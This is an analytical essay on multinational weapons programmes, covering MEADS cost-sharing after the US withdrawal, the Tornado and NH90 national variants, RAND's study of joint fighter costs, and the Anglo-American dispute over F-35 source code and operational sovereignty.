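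Germany chose MEADS in June 2015 as the basis for TLVS, its own successor to Patriot, which it expected to cost about €4 billion. Negotiations with Lockheed and the European missile company MBDA lasted almost six years, and the expected price rose. In 2021 the defence ministry shelved the project and decided to modernise Patriot instead. Germany now fields Patriot, the shorter-range IRIS-T SLM and Israel's Arrow 3, which intercepts longer-range ballistic missiles. Germany did get something from MEADS, since the IRIS-T SLM uses the missile it originally developed to go with that system.

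Italy did not join the German project. It fields SAMP/T, which it developed with France, and has ordered an improved version.

The US Army still relies on Patriot. It has since developed a new Patriot radar that covers all directions, and a command network that connects launchers and sensors from different systems. The Army evidently still wanted much of what MEADS had promised, but preferred to get it through national programmes.

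### When the largest partner leaves

France's early departure barely interrupted MEADS, but the US departure was much harder to absorb because the United States was paying more than half the cost.

If a partner paying a fraction *s* of the cost leaves and the others keep their relative shares, each remaining partner's bill is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). The table applies this formula to the work that remained after the MoU ceiling. It assumes that the Pentagon's minimum estimate of $974 million was 58 per cent of the total, which would then be about $1.68 billion.

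| | United States ($ million) | Germany ($ million) | Italy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stay | 974 | 420 | 285 |
| Italy leaves | 1,173 | 506 | – |
| The United States leaves | – | 1,000 | 680 |

Italy's departure would have raised the other two countries' development bills by 20 per cent, while the American departure raised the bills of those remaining by 140 per cent. The US Army had also originally planned to field 16 battalions, and without that order the two European countries would have had to spread the fixed costs of production over far fewer systems.

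Germany and Italy also relied on the United States for the PAC-3 MSE missile, the coding equipment for secure communications and the exciter, a restricted component that generates the radar's signal. The Department of Defense had budgeted no money to support these items for MEADS after 2013, and expected its equipment back by the end of September 2014. Even with the money, Germany and Italy would have needed American permission and help to complete the same system.

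The withdrawal terms could not solve either problem. They probably helped Germany and Italy get the last American payments and the flight tests, but the MoU covered only development, so the Americans owed them nothing for declining to buy. The United States could accept this outcome because it already had Patriot in service and could improve it at its own pace. According to Inside Defense, the United States planned in 2012 to spend more than $2 billion on those improvements.

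The two ministers had also warned that an American withdrawal would set a bad precedent for transatlantic cooperation. GAO had reported the same concern in 1998, when American and European officials suggested that the United States might come to be seen as an unreliable partner. The damage to America's reputation evidently did not stop Germany from later ordering American F-35s and more Patriots, although after Russia's invasion of Ukraine it needed weapons quickly and had few alternatives. Developing another weapon with the United States would require more trust than buying finished ones, because Germany would again have to rely on Congress to pay every year.

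## National variants: Tornado and NH90

Partners who cannot agree on one requirement can sometimes avoid a split by building national variants, which are versions of the shared design changed to meet one country's requirement. Britain, Germany and Italy built the Tornado as a common bomber, and Britain then developed it into an interceptor that its partners did not want. That arrangement worked tolerably well. But so many customers asked for their own configuration of the NH90 helicopter that the makers struggled for two decades to deliver and support them all.

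### Three depths of difference

The cost of a variant depends partly on how much of the design it changes. Loadable settings change the least. They are data, such as radio frequencies or a library of enemy radars, that ground crews load into otherwise identical aircraft.

Optional equipment is a bigger change, because one country adds or swaps a physical part. In 1992, the Eurofighter partners offered Germany simpler fittings in the same airframe. Norway's F-35A has a drag chute to help it stop on icy runways, and according to SLDinfo's *The Maturing of F-35 Manufacturing and Crafting Synergy Among Suppliers* (2015), it is built on the same production line in Fort Worth as the others.

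A changed structure, such as a longer fuselage or a larger wing, is the deepest difference. It alters the aircraft's weight, balance and strength.

| Depth | Shared testing | Spare parts | Upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadable settings | Partners test the aircraft once, and each country checks its own data | All interchangeable | One upgrade suits everyone if the data format stays the same |
| Optional equipment | Engineers retest whatever the new part affects, such as shared software or the power supply | Common except for the added part | Engineers check each upgrade against every national fit |
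| Changed structure | Engineers repeat many of the flight and strength tests | Separate stocks for every changed part | Some upgrades need a new design for each version |

Keeping separate stocks of spare parts is expensive. Breakdowns are irregular, so each air force keeps a reserve above its average need. If several equal fleets break down independently, a shared reserve needs to grow only with the square root of the number of fleets. Four air forces that each needed 20 extra gearboxes, or 80 in all, could share a pool of 40. Britain, the Netherlands, France and Belgium support the Spey marine engine together, and the National Audit Office found that pooling spares saved them 20 per cent a year. Sharing engineering work after the engine entered service cut the cost of that work by 30 per cent.

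### One bomber for three air forces

France left a joint swing-wing aircraft project with Britain in June 1967. Britain then approached Germany, Italy and three smaller countries that wanted to replace the American F-104 fighter. According to *The Birth of Tornado* (2002), the Royal Air Force Historical Society's record of a seminar with people who had worked on the project, Britain wanted to attack airfields and supply routes with conventional and nuclear weapons. Germany wanted to deliver only nuclear weapons, so it could accept less range and a smaller load.

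Britain had already given up a good deal of range. The TSR2, a national bomber that the government cancelled in 1965, would have reached targets 1,000 miles away and returned. The Franco-British aircraft would have reached targets 600 miles away. In July 1968 British negotiators asked for 450 miles and had permission to accept 400. The head of the RAF feared that the partners would keep cutting the specification to save money and recommended working with France or the United States, or building a British aircraft.

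In January 1969 the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) proposed a twin-engine two-seater, while the German company MBB proposed a single-engine single-seater. The Germans accepted two engines within weeks, after BAC showed them a study that found a twin-engine aircraft more cost-effective, largely because it could survive an engine failure.

The Tornado partners took more than a year to agree on a second seat. Meanwhile, the companies designed single-seat and two-seat versions with the same fuselage length. The second seat replaced a fuel tank, and the lost fuel went into the wings. BAC used a cockpit mock-up to persuade the German air force that one man could not operate the weapons to full effect. In March 1970 the three remaining partners, Britain, Germany and Italy, settled on a two-seater. They had agreed on one airframe, with national differences in electronics and weapons.

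### Britain's interceptor

Britain also needed to stop Soviet bombers approaching over the North Sea and the Atlantic. Germany and Italy had little use for an aircraft designed for this, so Britain developed an interceptor variant of the Tornado alone. The British government approved development in March 1976, two months after a minister told parliament that the initial design studies were complete (Hansard, 1976). It planned for 165 of its 385 Tornados to be interceptors.

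The interceptor differed structurally from the bomber. Dinger's Aviation Pages, an enthusiast's site, gives its length as 18.08 metres, compared with 16.72 for the bomber. The longer fuselage made room for more fuel and for four Skyflash missiles under the belly. The interceptor also had a new British radar, Foxhunter. The Federation of American Scientists puts the commonality between the two versions at 80 per cent.

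Britain paid the extra cost of the interceptor variant. A written answer in Hansard (1976) estimated production costs of £5.29 million for each common bomber and £6.5 million for each interceptor, or 23 per cent more. For 165 aircraft, the extra production cost comes to about £200 million, on top of the cost of developing the variant.

The interceptor also gave Britain a larger share of the work, because the partners divided work and costs by the number of aircraft each planned to buy. In 1972 Germany planned to buy 324, Italy 100 and Britain 385, which entitled Britain to 48 per cent. If Britain had planned to buy only the 220 bombers, its share would have been 34 per cent.

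The Foxhunter radar caused most of the trouble. In January 1987 a minister admitted that it did not yet fully meet the RAF's requirements and had contributed to delays and extra costs (Hansard, 1987). Three years later industry was still fitting interim-standard sets, and the government expected to start upgrading them to the full standard in 1991 (Hansard, 1990). Interceptors sent to the Gulf received some of the improvements early. The government then extended these to every squadron but dropped a wider upgrade of the weapon system (Hansard, 1991). Only Britain had chosen Foxhunter for its Tornados, so the delay did not hold up the German and Italian bombers.

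The finished interceptor did the job Britain wanted it for, but not much else. A minister quoted in Hansard (1987) praised its range and its ability to stay on patrol. Ritchie notes that it was a long-range bomber interceptor, not an agile fighter, which is why the RAF still needed the aircraft that became the Typhoon. About 200 of the roughly 990 Tornados built were interceptors, including 24 for Saudi Arabia. Italy had not wanted the interceptor in the 1970s, but it leased 24 from Britain in the 1990s while it waited for the Typhoon.

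The bombers also became less alike. The National Audit Office found that only 30 per cent of modifications to the Tornado were common to all three countries. Some of the rest must have been changes to the interceptor, which Germany and Italy could not have shared. But the auditors also blamed the partners for assuming, without much analysis, that their air forces would operate the aircraft in the same way. Partners may generally be too optimistic about how similar their needs will be. Around 2000, almost two thirds of the joint programmes that Britain had not yet brought into service were expected to have no British variant.

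### NH90: two versions for fourteen countries

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded the NH90 programme. Britain took part in the early studies but left in 1987. The four founders planned two versions, one to carry troops and one to fly from ships and hunt submarines. The defence publisher Janes counts 597 helicopters on contract, including 131 for Germany, 116 for Italy and 101 for France. NHIndustries, the joint company that manages the programme, still lists two versions on its page *The central hub of the NH90 programme*, but for 14 countries and 18 operators.

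Customers' changes to these two versions range from seat layouts to sensors, weapons and mission equipment, according to Janes. Defense Industry Daily's *NH90* reports that at least six countries chose the same electronic warfare suite, which detects radars and missiles, while Sweden chose one from Saab and Norway chose an American one. Sweden also changed the helicopter's structure by raising the cabin roof 24 centimetres.

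Each electronic warfare suite exchanges data with the helicopter's computers, so engineers have to test the shared software with every suite that customers choose. Ten optional items also allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations. The NH90's makers built only a small fraction of the possible configurations, but Shephard Media's *NHI looks to standardise NH90 programme* says the vast number of variants hampered the programme. By the 200th delivery, the makers were offering new customers a single flexible configuration.

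Authorities have to certify a configuration before crews can use it on operations. To avoid waiting, several countries accepted helicopters in an interim configuration and later took them out of service to complete them. Sweden ordered 18 NH90s in 2001, but ten years later it had so few usable ones that it bought 15 American Black Hawks, which it needed in Afghanistan.

Helicopters that had already been delivered were often unavailable too. Bruno Even, the head of Airbus Helicopters, admitted to Janes that the company had not yet solved the NH90's availability problems. Its recovery plan, launched in 2021, has 22 initiatives in areas such as product support, scheduling and supplier management. These are support and management problems, but a large number of variants makes all of them harder.

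German figures also suggest that variants are only part of the explanation. The German defence ministry reported that an average of 13 of its 58 NH90s, or 22 per cent, were ready for use in 2017. Germany was a founding partner with the largest order, so it should have suffered less than most from an unusual configuration. The same proportion of its CH-53s, a much older American design, were ready (16 of 72), so Germany evidently had trouble keeping other helicopters flying too.

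### Norway sends its helicopters back

Norway ordered 14 naval NH90s in 2001 for its frigates and coast guard, with delivery due by the end of 2008. It terminated the contract in June 2022. The Norwegian Armed Forces' *Norway terminates its contract for the NH90* says that only eight had arrived in a fully operational configuration. The fleet needed to fly 3,900 hours a year but had recently averaged about 700. An official review had concluded that the helicopters would not meet the requirement even if Norway spent a lot more money on them.

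Late delivery can explain only about half of the missing hours. If eight of the 14 helicopters had flown as much as Norway planned, they would have provided about 2,230 hours. The fleet flew 1,500 hours fewer than that, so the helicopters Norway had must also have flown far less than planned.

Norway's configuration probably contributed to the late delivery. Norway was a small customer with two naval roles and its own electronic warfare suite, so the makers had to complete and certify a version that would sell only 14 aircraft. The low flying hours look more like the result of failures in maintenance and spare parts supply, which affected other customers too. The published evidence is not detailed enough to separate these causes more precisely.

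NHIndustries called the termination "legally groundless", according to Janes (2022). Norway went to court, and Defense-Aerospace's *NH Industries Pays Norway €305 Million to End Litigation* puts Norway's claim at about €2.86 billion, including refunds, support costs and part of the price of replacement helicopters. The manufacturers filed counterclaims.

The two sides settled in November 2025 with the help of mediators at the Oslo District Court, so no court ruled on who was at fault. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Settlement concerning the Norwegian NH90-program* (2025), NHIndustries paid €305 million on top of about €70 million that Norway had already received from bank guarantees. The total is about 13 per cent of the claim, or about $430 million at the exchange rate used in Free Malaysia Today's *Airbus-led group to pay Norway US$351mil over cancelled helicopters* (2025).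 Norway therefore recovered most of the roughly $474 million it had paid under the contract, but little or nothing for interest, support or the years without helicopters.

Norway also returned the helicopters and their spare parts, and NHIndustries said it would make available to other users any parts that were in demand. This suggests that a general shortage of common parts was one of the programme's problems, and that Norway's helicopters still had many parts in common with those of other users.

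### Australia retires its fleet early

Australia ordered 47 NH90s for its army and navy and had expected to fly them until 2037. In December 2021 its government decided to replace them with Black Hawks. Officials later said the fleet had not met its contracted availability and had cost more to run than expected. In July 2023 one of the helicopters crashed into the sea off Queensland, killing its crew of four. That September the government announced that the fleet would not fly again. The crash brought the retirement forward by about 15 months, but the government had already decided on it because of availability and cost.

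There is less reason to blame national variants for Australia's problems than for Norway's. Australia bought a fairly ordinary version of the troop transport, and New Zealand has kept a similar one in service, although its fleet is much smaller. In 2014 Australia's national auditor criticised the decision to buy a helicopter whose design was still immature. It also reported that a gunner firing from the doorway obstructed soldiers trying to get out. In that respect the common design did not meet the army's requirement, and a more extensive national variant might have helped.

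### RAND's comparison of joint and separate programmes

No single country has built an equivalent of the NH90 alone, so nobody can measure what the variants cost. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013), a study for the US Air Force by the American research institute RAND, attempted a broader comparison. It looked at cost growth in four aircraft that two or more US armed services developed jointly and in four that a single service developed.

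The joint aircraft were the F-35, the V-22 tiltrotor, a trainer and a radar aircraft. Nine years after full development began, their estimated cost had risen by an average of 65 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the others.

RAND then asked whether sharing could save enough to make up for this. In its hypothetical case, two services buying equal numbers of an identical fighter would together save half the development cost and 13 per cent of the production cost. The table applies RAND's average cost growth for each phase to these savings, with the planned cost of two separate programmes set at 100.

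| | Two separate programmes, planned | Two separate programmes, after nine years | One joint programme, planned | One joint programme, after nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 20 | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| Production | 80 | 98 | 70 | 114 |
| Total | 100 | 123 | 80 | 131 |

The joint programme starts 20 per cent cheaper than separate programmes but ends up about 6 per cent more expensive. RAND treats the two as roughly equal in cost because the gap between them varied from year to year. Operating the aircraft together would save another 2.9 per cent of running costs, too little to change the result.

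On these figures, joint development is still cheaper than two separate programmes. It costs about 1.34 times as much as one service's separate programme, close to the 1.41 that the square-root rule gives for two partners. The joint programme loses its cost advantage in production, because national variants reduce the number of identical parts.

RAND blames much of the cost growth on the difficulty of fitting different requirements into one design, and the F-35 is its main example. The aircraft has one version for ordinary runways, one that lands vertically and one for aircraft carriers, and the programme aimed for 80 per cent commonality among them. When full development began in 2001, each version shared about 45 to 70 per cent of its airframe, by weight, with the others. By 2008 this had fallen to 27 to 43 per cent.

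These percentages depend heavily on how analysts count "cousin" parts, which are similar but not identical. The F-35 programme office treated such parts as 82 per cent common, while the Pentagon's cost analysts, whose definition RAND used, put the figure at 25 per cent. The programme's own head, Christopher Bogdan, later estimated overall commonality at only 20 to 25 per cent. *All For One and All for All*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him describing the result as "almost like three separate production lines".

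RAND's sample is small, and the ranges of cost growth overlap, at 40 to 97 per cent for the joint aircraft and −2 to 48 per cent for the others. The joint group also included the V-22 and the vertical-landing F-35, which would have been difficult for anyone to build, so sharing may not be the main reason for the group's cost growth.

The study also compared the armed services of one country, not different states. The US services share one government, which can order them to cooperate, and they do not demand work in proportion to their payments, so joint programmes between states would probably cost more. But the United States could afford separate fighters for its services, while many European countries could not afford to develop even one. RAND's advice to avoid joint aircraft unless the services have identical and stable requirements is therefore harder for those countries to follow. RAND's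 follow-up, *Where Commonality Can Work in a Sixth-Gen Fighter* (2015), directed this warning at programmes that try to share as much of the airframe as possible between variants.

### When a variant keeps partners together

RAND examined 11 joint fighter programmes from before the F-35. Eight of them lost a partner or ended very early, usually because of conflicts over performance and design. The Tornado partners avoided such a conflict over the interceptor because Britain's extra requirement was separable, so British engineers could design, test and repair the new parts without making the other air forces wait. Britain also paid for it. Germany and Italy therefore had no reason to object, and Britain did not need to leave the programme to get its interceptor.

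Britain's interceptor version of the Tornado required structural changes, yet it caused the Tornado partners less trouble than many smaller changes caused the NH90 programme. One reason is that Britain was buying 165 interceptors, which spread the cost of developing them. If a variant costs €100 million to design and certify, that adds €0.6 million per aircraft for an order of 165, but €7.1 million per aircraft for an order of 14. Another reason is that the NH90's national versions relied on the same manufacturers, software and supply of spare parts, so work for one customer could delay work for another.

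Some national requirements affect every version of a shared design, even if the customer who wants them is willing to pay. RAND found that nearly all US Air Force designs became 900 to 1,400 kilograms heavier when engineers modified them to share an airframe with a carrier aircraft. A carrier version of the Franco-German fighter might have made the German version heavier too, even if France had paid for the changes.

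National variants are easy to agree to when partners sign, because nobody has to budget yet for testing every upgrade on every version over the following 30 years. A country that pays only to develop its variant leaves the others to pay part of those later costs. Partners could avoid this by charging each country for retesting and separate spares throughout the aircraft's life, or by leaving it to support its own equipment, as Israel does with much of the equipment on its F-35I. The same rule could apply to behavioural versions of a shared AI model if each needed new safety tests after every update. Some countries would then probably decide that the common version was good enough.

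## Operational sovereignty: the dispute over F-35 software

Britain could turn the Tornado into an interceptor because British companies had helped to design the aircraft and knew how to change it. But in the F-35 programme, which Britain also joined, the American company Lockheed Martin leads the design, and the United States keeps the source code, the human-readable text programmers need to change the aircraft's software freely. Between 2005 and 2009 the two governments argued over what this meant for Britain's operational sovereignty, its ability to use, maintain and upgrade the aircraft without American permission. The argument returned in 2025, when Europeans began to ask whether the United States could ground F-35s it had already sold them.

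### Six powers

Operational sovereignty covers a state's power to do at least six things: fly its aircraft without permission, maintain them, load its own data about enemy radars, add weapons, change the source code, and certify that a modified aircraft is safe and ready for combat. A state can have some of these powers without the others, though ministers and journalists have often treated them as one.

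The F-35's software has about eight million lines of code (Cenciotti 2009, *F-35 JSF*). Joel Johnson, an analyst quoted in Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*, said the source code controls everything from weapons integration to radar to flight dynamics. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, which the aircraft's computers can run. An air force can load the machine code and fly with it, but working out from it how such a large program functions is extremely difficult, and changing one part without upsetting another is even harder.

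The mission data file is a separate library that the program consults. When the aircraft's receivers pick up a radar signal, the program compares features such as its frequency and pulse pattern with the entries in the file. If it finds a match, it shows the pilot what kind of radar it is and how dangerous it may be. An aircraft with an outdated file can still fly, but it may not recognise a new air-defence system. Specialists can rewrite the file without being able to change the source code, but they need tools that produce the right format and a laboratory with the aircraft's own electronics to test the result.

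On the ground, the F-35 relies on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which tracks the condition of each aircraft, its parts and its pilots' training. Steve Over of Lockheed told the House of Commons Defence Committee that all mission planning and maintenance is "funnelled through ALIS" (*Oral evidence*, 2017). In 2020 the Pentagon decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), but the change has taken much longer than planned.

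| Power | What it depends on | What a partner such as Britain has |
|---|---|---|
| Fly without permission | A working aircraft, a trained crew, a mission plan | Yes, while parts and support last |
| Maintain | Spare parts, repair instructions, ALIS or ODIN | Routine maintenance, with parts from a shared supply |
| Load its own mission data | Intelligence on radars, software tools, a test laboratory | Yes, through a shared laboratory in Florida |
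| Add weapons | Changes to the aircraft's software, flight tests | Only with Lockheed and the joint programme office |
| Change the source code | The code, and the tools to compile and test it | No |
| Certify the result | Design data and test results | Its own decision, based largely on American evidence |

A state that cannot maintain its aircraft will eventually struggle to fly them. A fully stocked squadron can take off today even if the United States objects, but it will have trouble once it runs out of an essential part. Adding a weapon usually requires changing the source code, because the aircraft has to pass target data to the missile, open the bay doors in time and stay stable after the release. A state without the code has to persuade whoever holds it to make the change.

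Certification limits what a state could do even if it had the code. Jeff Babione, who ran the F-35 programme at Lockheed, told the same committee that the original tests covered 65,000 test points and nearly 9,000 flying hours. A country that on its own rewrote the flight software would have to repeat the tests its change affected, and without the design data it might not know which tests those were.

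### What $2 billion bought

Britain was the first foreign partner. In the January 2001 memorandum of understanding on development, it promised $2 billion, about 8 per cent of the expected cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2010). This made it the only Level 1 partner. Italy paid $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million to join at Level 2, while Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid between $125 million and $175 million each to join at Level 3. Countries that paid more had more say over the requirement and the design, and better access to the technology.

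Peter Ruddock, the head of Lockheed's British subsidiary, told the Defence Committee that the $2 billion gave Britain a "one quarter share at the table" with the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, a generous share for 8 per cent of the money. Lockheed also said British companies make 15 per cent of every F-35. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, a Cranfield University paper by Moore, Young and colleagues (2010), adds that Britain does not pay the usual research surcharge on American weapons and receives a share of the levies on sales to other countries. According to *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*, the software developed for Britain's portion of the aircraft stayed in the country. None of these accounts lists access to the rest of the code among the benefits.

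### Drayson's warning

British worries about access go back at least to 2004, when the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, raised technology transfer in a letter to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. In 2005 the Defence Committee said Britain must be able to maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently. It questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme without assurances that it would get the information it needed.

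On 14 March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, put Britain's case to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, he said Britain had to be able to "integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain" the aircraft "without recourse to others", and needed enough information to decide whether the aircraft was "fit to fight". Otherwise he would not sign the next MoU, which covered production, support and later development. Taken literally, his demands covered nearly all six powers, which Britain could not have had without the source code.

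Tom Burbage, Lockheed's general manager for the programme, called the issue more emotional than factual. He said technology transfer issues had not stopped any partner's companies from working, though he admitted that licensing was cumbersome. Britain would not receive aircraft until 2014, and the United States did not release technology that far in advance. Burbage was right that routine cooperation worked well. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States approved 99.8 per cent of licences for defence trade with Britain. But this did not answer Drayson, who was asking what Britain could do with the finished aircraft.

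Britain also objected when the Bush administration sought to cancel the F136, an alternative F-35 engine that Britain's Rolls-Royce was developing with General Electric. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Britain's top procurement official threatened to leave the programme if the engine was cancelled and the technology dispute remained unresolved. Britain stayed after the United States cancelled the engine in 2011, so it probably cared more about the aircraft than the engine.

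### From the Bush-Blair statement to the signature

In May 2006, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a joint statement, quoted in Flight International, agreeing that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" its F-35s and so retain operational sovereignty. The statement omitted two things Drayson had asked for in March, the ability to integrate new equipment and the ability to act "without recourse to others". Its promise on upgrades could therefore hold even if Britain had to rely on Lockheed to do the programming. Flight International expected Lockheed to continue needing American export licences, although an agreement between the governments should guarantee their approval.

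In July two senior procurement officials, Kenneth Krieg for the United States and Sir Peter Spencer for Britain, signed a statement of principles. Classified annexes on particular technologies were to follow by November, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009).

The Defence Committee was still not satisfied in December. Flight International reported that the committee wanted the ministry to put most of its effort and money into a "Plan B" if the assurances did not arrive by the end of the year. Earlier studies had looked at carrier versions of the American F/A-18, the Rafale and the Typhoon, and at keeping the Harrier longer. Drayson told the Daily Telegraph that unless Britain controlled the software, the Americans could in effect have the aircraft "switched off" without warning, according to a blog post quoting the newspaper, *U.S. Refuses to Hand Over Fighter Source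 Code to UK* (jeremy, 2006).

Britain had poor alternatives to the F-35. It was planning two aircraft carriers around the vertical-landing version, and Moore and colleagues point out that it would have had to redesign the ships, for example by adding catapults, if that version failed. The United States had less to lose. Britain's $2 billion contribution was 8 per cent of the development cost, which implies a total of about $25 billion, and Britain had already spent $1.1 billion of its share by March 2006. If it had withheld the rest, the United States would have had to cover less than 4 per cent of the total. The United States would also have lost an order for about 150 aircraft and the political support of its closest ally, and these losses were probably Britain's best arguments.

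Drayson signed the MoU in Washington on 12 December 2006. He said he had received the necessary assurances on technology transfer, and Flight International reported that operational sovereignty included the ability to modify the aircraft to meet national requirements. *UK signs deal on Joint Strike Fighter* (Cornwell, 2006) reports his own example, which was that the Americans would allow an unbroken British chain of command and Britain would not need US Air Force personnel on its carriers. That example covers only flying and perhaps maintaining the aircraft, not changing its software.

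Signing did not oblige Britain to buy any F-35s. Cornwell puts the immediate commitment at £34 million, and Drayson said he had not ruled out a Plan B. The government later told the Defence Committee that it would monitor progress "very closely before committing to purchase aircraft", as DefenceTalk reported.

### Australia and the other partners

Australia made nearly the same demand as Britain. Rear Admiral Raydon Gates, the head of its defence staff in Washington, told the senators that Australia needed guaranteed access to the data and technology to operate and support the F-35 before it could join the next phase. He did not ask to do everything "without recourse to others". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Would It Reduce Cost?* reports that he said at the same round of hearings that Australia's highest priority was meeting the targets for cost, schedule and capability. Australia also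 signed in December 2006. Three years later it postponed a decision on 72 aircraft until 2012 because it wanted firmer cost estimates.

The other partners cared mostly about getting work for their companies. In 2003 and 2004 Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Turkey had complained about how little they were getting, and threatened to reduce their part in the programme or buy European fighters. The F-35 programme does not use fair return, so companies have to compete for contracts. Governments therefore negotiated hard before signing. Turkey agreed to sign after it got a package worth $4.2 billion, and Norway held out for a better offer.

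These differences weakened Britain's position. If all eight partners had refused to sign without the source code, the United States would have risked losing several hundred orders. But Lockheed could satisfy most of the partners with contracts.

### The refusal of 2009

In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who handled international affairs for the F-35 programme, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes* (Wolf, 2009) named Britain as the country that had publicly sought the code. The refusal also covered Australia and Israel. Schreiber said the United States would instead set up a "reprogramming facility" to develop the software and send upgrades to everyone who flew the aircraft.

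Anyone who obtained the code would learn how the aircraft's sensors work and perhaps how to defeat them. An observer quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) worried less about British officials than about people from other European countries who might work for them. Keeping control of the code also has a commercial advantage. Defense Industry Daily noted that nobody had explained the terms on which allies could use the new facility, or whether Lockheed could delay upgrades that helped competing products.

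Britain's ministry of defence replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving what it would need later, according to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. The ministry added that this was still the basis of the 2006 agreements. A congressional source gave another reason for Britain's restraint, saying that it wanted the Senate to approve a treaty that would ease defence trade well beyond the F-35, and that a quarrel might endanger it.

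### A broken promise or a smaller one?

Several writers thought that the United States had gone back on its word. Defense Industry Daily described reports of American "backtracking", and Moore and colleagues wrote that Washington had reopened a dispute the two leaders had settled in 2006. Cornwell had reported that Britain was threatening to leave unless it got the "software codes" and other technology to operate the aircraft independently, so when Britain signed, readers could reasonably conclude that it had got them.

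However, the published agreements promise operational sovereignty and do not mention source code. When Drayson signed in 2006, Schreiber said that the United States saw no problem in meeting the partners' operational sovereignty requirements. In 2009 Schreiber refused to share the code and said that everybody was "satisfied". He evidently thought the partners could have operational sovereignty without the code. The British ministry did not claim to have been promised the code either. According to the Reuters headline, Britain expected to receive "codes", but the ministry mentioned only "data" in its statement.

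Britain therefore probably settled for less than source code in 2006 and described the result in language that suggested more. Classified annexes might contain a firmer promise, but Britain would then have had good reason to protest in 2009, when it had ordered only three aircraft, and yet it went on to order many more. The arrangement it accepted falls well short of Drayson's definition of March 2006, because a country that relies on an American facility for new software has recourse to others.

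### What the partners got

The partners did get considerable control over mission data. Australia, Canada and Britain share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where they write and test their own files, and Norway and Italy share another there. A Lockheed official quoted in Jennings's *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab* said the three-country laboratory lets its members reprogramme mission data quickly for "sovereign missions".

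These laboratories still depend on the United States. They are on an American base, and they need new equipment and tools when the aircraft's software changes. The Pentagon gave Lockheed a $106.94 million contract, running until December 2029, to prepare the three-country laboratory for Block 4, the current series of F-35 upgrades. The partners can decide what their files contain, but they cannot easily produce them if the United States denies them access.

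Lockheed described Britain's rights over ALIS less generously in writing than it had in oral evidence to MPs. In October 2017 Ruddock told MPs that Britain had "sovereign ownership" of its ALIS software and could modify and use it without American support "for a period". When Ruth Smeeth MP asked how Britain would change the system after finding a problem, Babione said Britain would typically go back to the joint programme office. Ruddock insisted that Britain could make changes alone but thought it would not want to, because it would lose the benefits of a common system. In written evidence reported in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Unclear for take-off?* (2017), Lockheed said that it keeps the intellectual property and that Britain has "complete and unfettered use" of ALIS for its own operations. It also said that the US government may use the technical data for any purpose,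 including passing it to other countries and Lockheed's competitors.

Britain has also added the British ASRAAM air-to-air missile and the Paveway IV bomb to its F-35s without having the source code. Norway persuaded the Americans to integrate its Joint Strike Missile, from which it expected up to $4.2 billion in revenue, and Israel won wider terms for its own equipment. Lam and Cozzarin, in *The Joint Strike Fighter / F-35 Program*, treat such arrangements as a way for partners to gain industrial benefits without the guaranteed work they would normally demand.

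Britain has to wait its turn to have its weapons integrated on the F-35. It now expects to use the Meteor air-to-air missile and Spear 3, a small cruise missile for attacking air defences from a distance, only in the early 2030s, years later than planned. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee wants a plan to fill the gap, according to UK Defence Journal. The National Audit Office blamed the delays partly on Britain's own contracts with its suppliers and partly on the low priority that the global programme gave to Meteor. There is no public evidence that Lockheed or the Pentagon delayed the missiles to protect American ones. Even so, a country that could change the code itself could at least decide which weapon to integrate first.

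### The Pentagon's own missing rights

The US government also lacks some of the technical data it needs to support the F-35 independently. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which technical data it owned, which it needed and what the missing data would cost. In 2023, GAO reported that a lack of technical data was still making repairs harder for the military. That year the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, called the failure to secure the data at the start of the programme "acquisition malpractice".

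This can be reconciled with Lockheed's statement to MPs that the American government has unlimited rights, because a licence to use data is of little help if the contract never required the company to deliver them. Under American procurement rules, the government also usually gets narrower rights to items that a company developed at its own expense. The partners negotiated with a government that could refuse them the source code but could not necessarily supply everything they needed to maintain the aircraft alone. Full independence would also have required an agreement with Lockheed, at a price that even the Pentagon had been unwilling to pay.

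### Turkey's removal

The White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme in July 2019, within a week of Turkey receiving its first shipments of Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. The Americans feared that the Russian system's radar could collect information on how to detect the F-35. Lockheed had formally handed over Turkey's first aircraft a year earlier, but they stayed in the United States for pilot training and never left.

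The United States only had to keep Turkey's F-35s on the ground in Arizona. The case is often cited as proof that Washington can disable an ally's F-35s, but it provides no evidence about the software of aircraft that are already abroad. It does show that an MoU and a share of the work offer limited protection. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, but the Pentagon was willing to spend the $500 million or more it expected to need to find other suppliers. It kept buying Turkish parts during the changeover.

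### The "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence. European newspapers then took up an old rumour that the F-35 contains a "kill switch", a hidden function that would let the Americans disable it remotely. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German company that makes radars for the rival Typhoon, told the newspaper Bild that this was more than a rumour, but offered no evidence. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* calls the story a false narrative and says that Britain operates its fleet independently.

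No partner can fully check the denial, because even the senior ones lack full access to the source code (Hunt 2025, *Access denied?*). A remote switch still seems unlikely, because American squadrons fly essentially the same software and an enemy who discovered the switch could use it against them. Exports would also collapse if a buyer found it.

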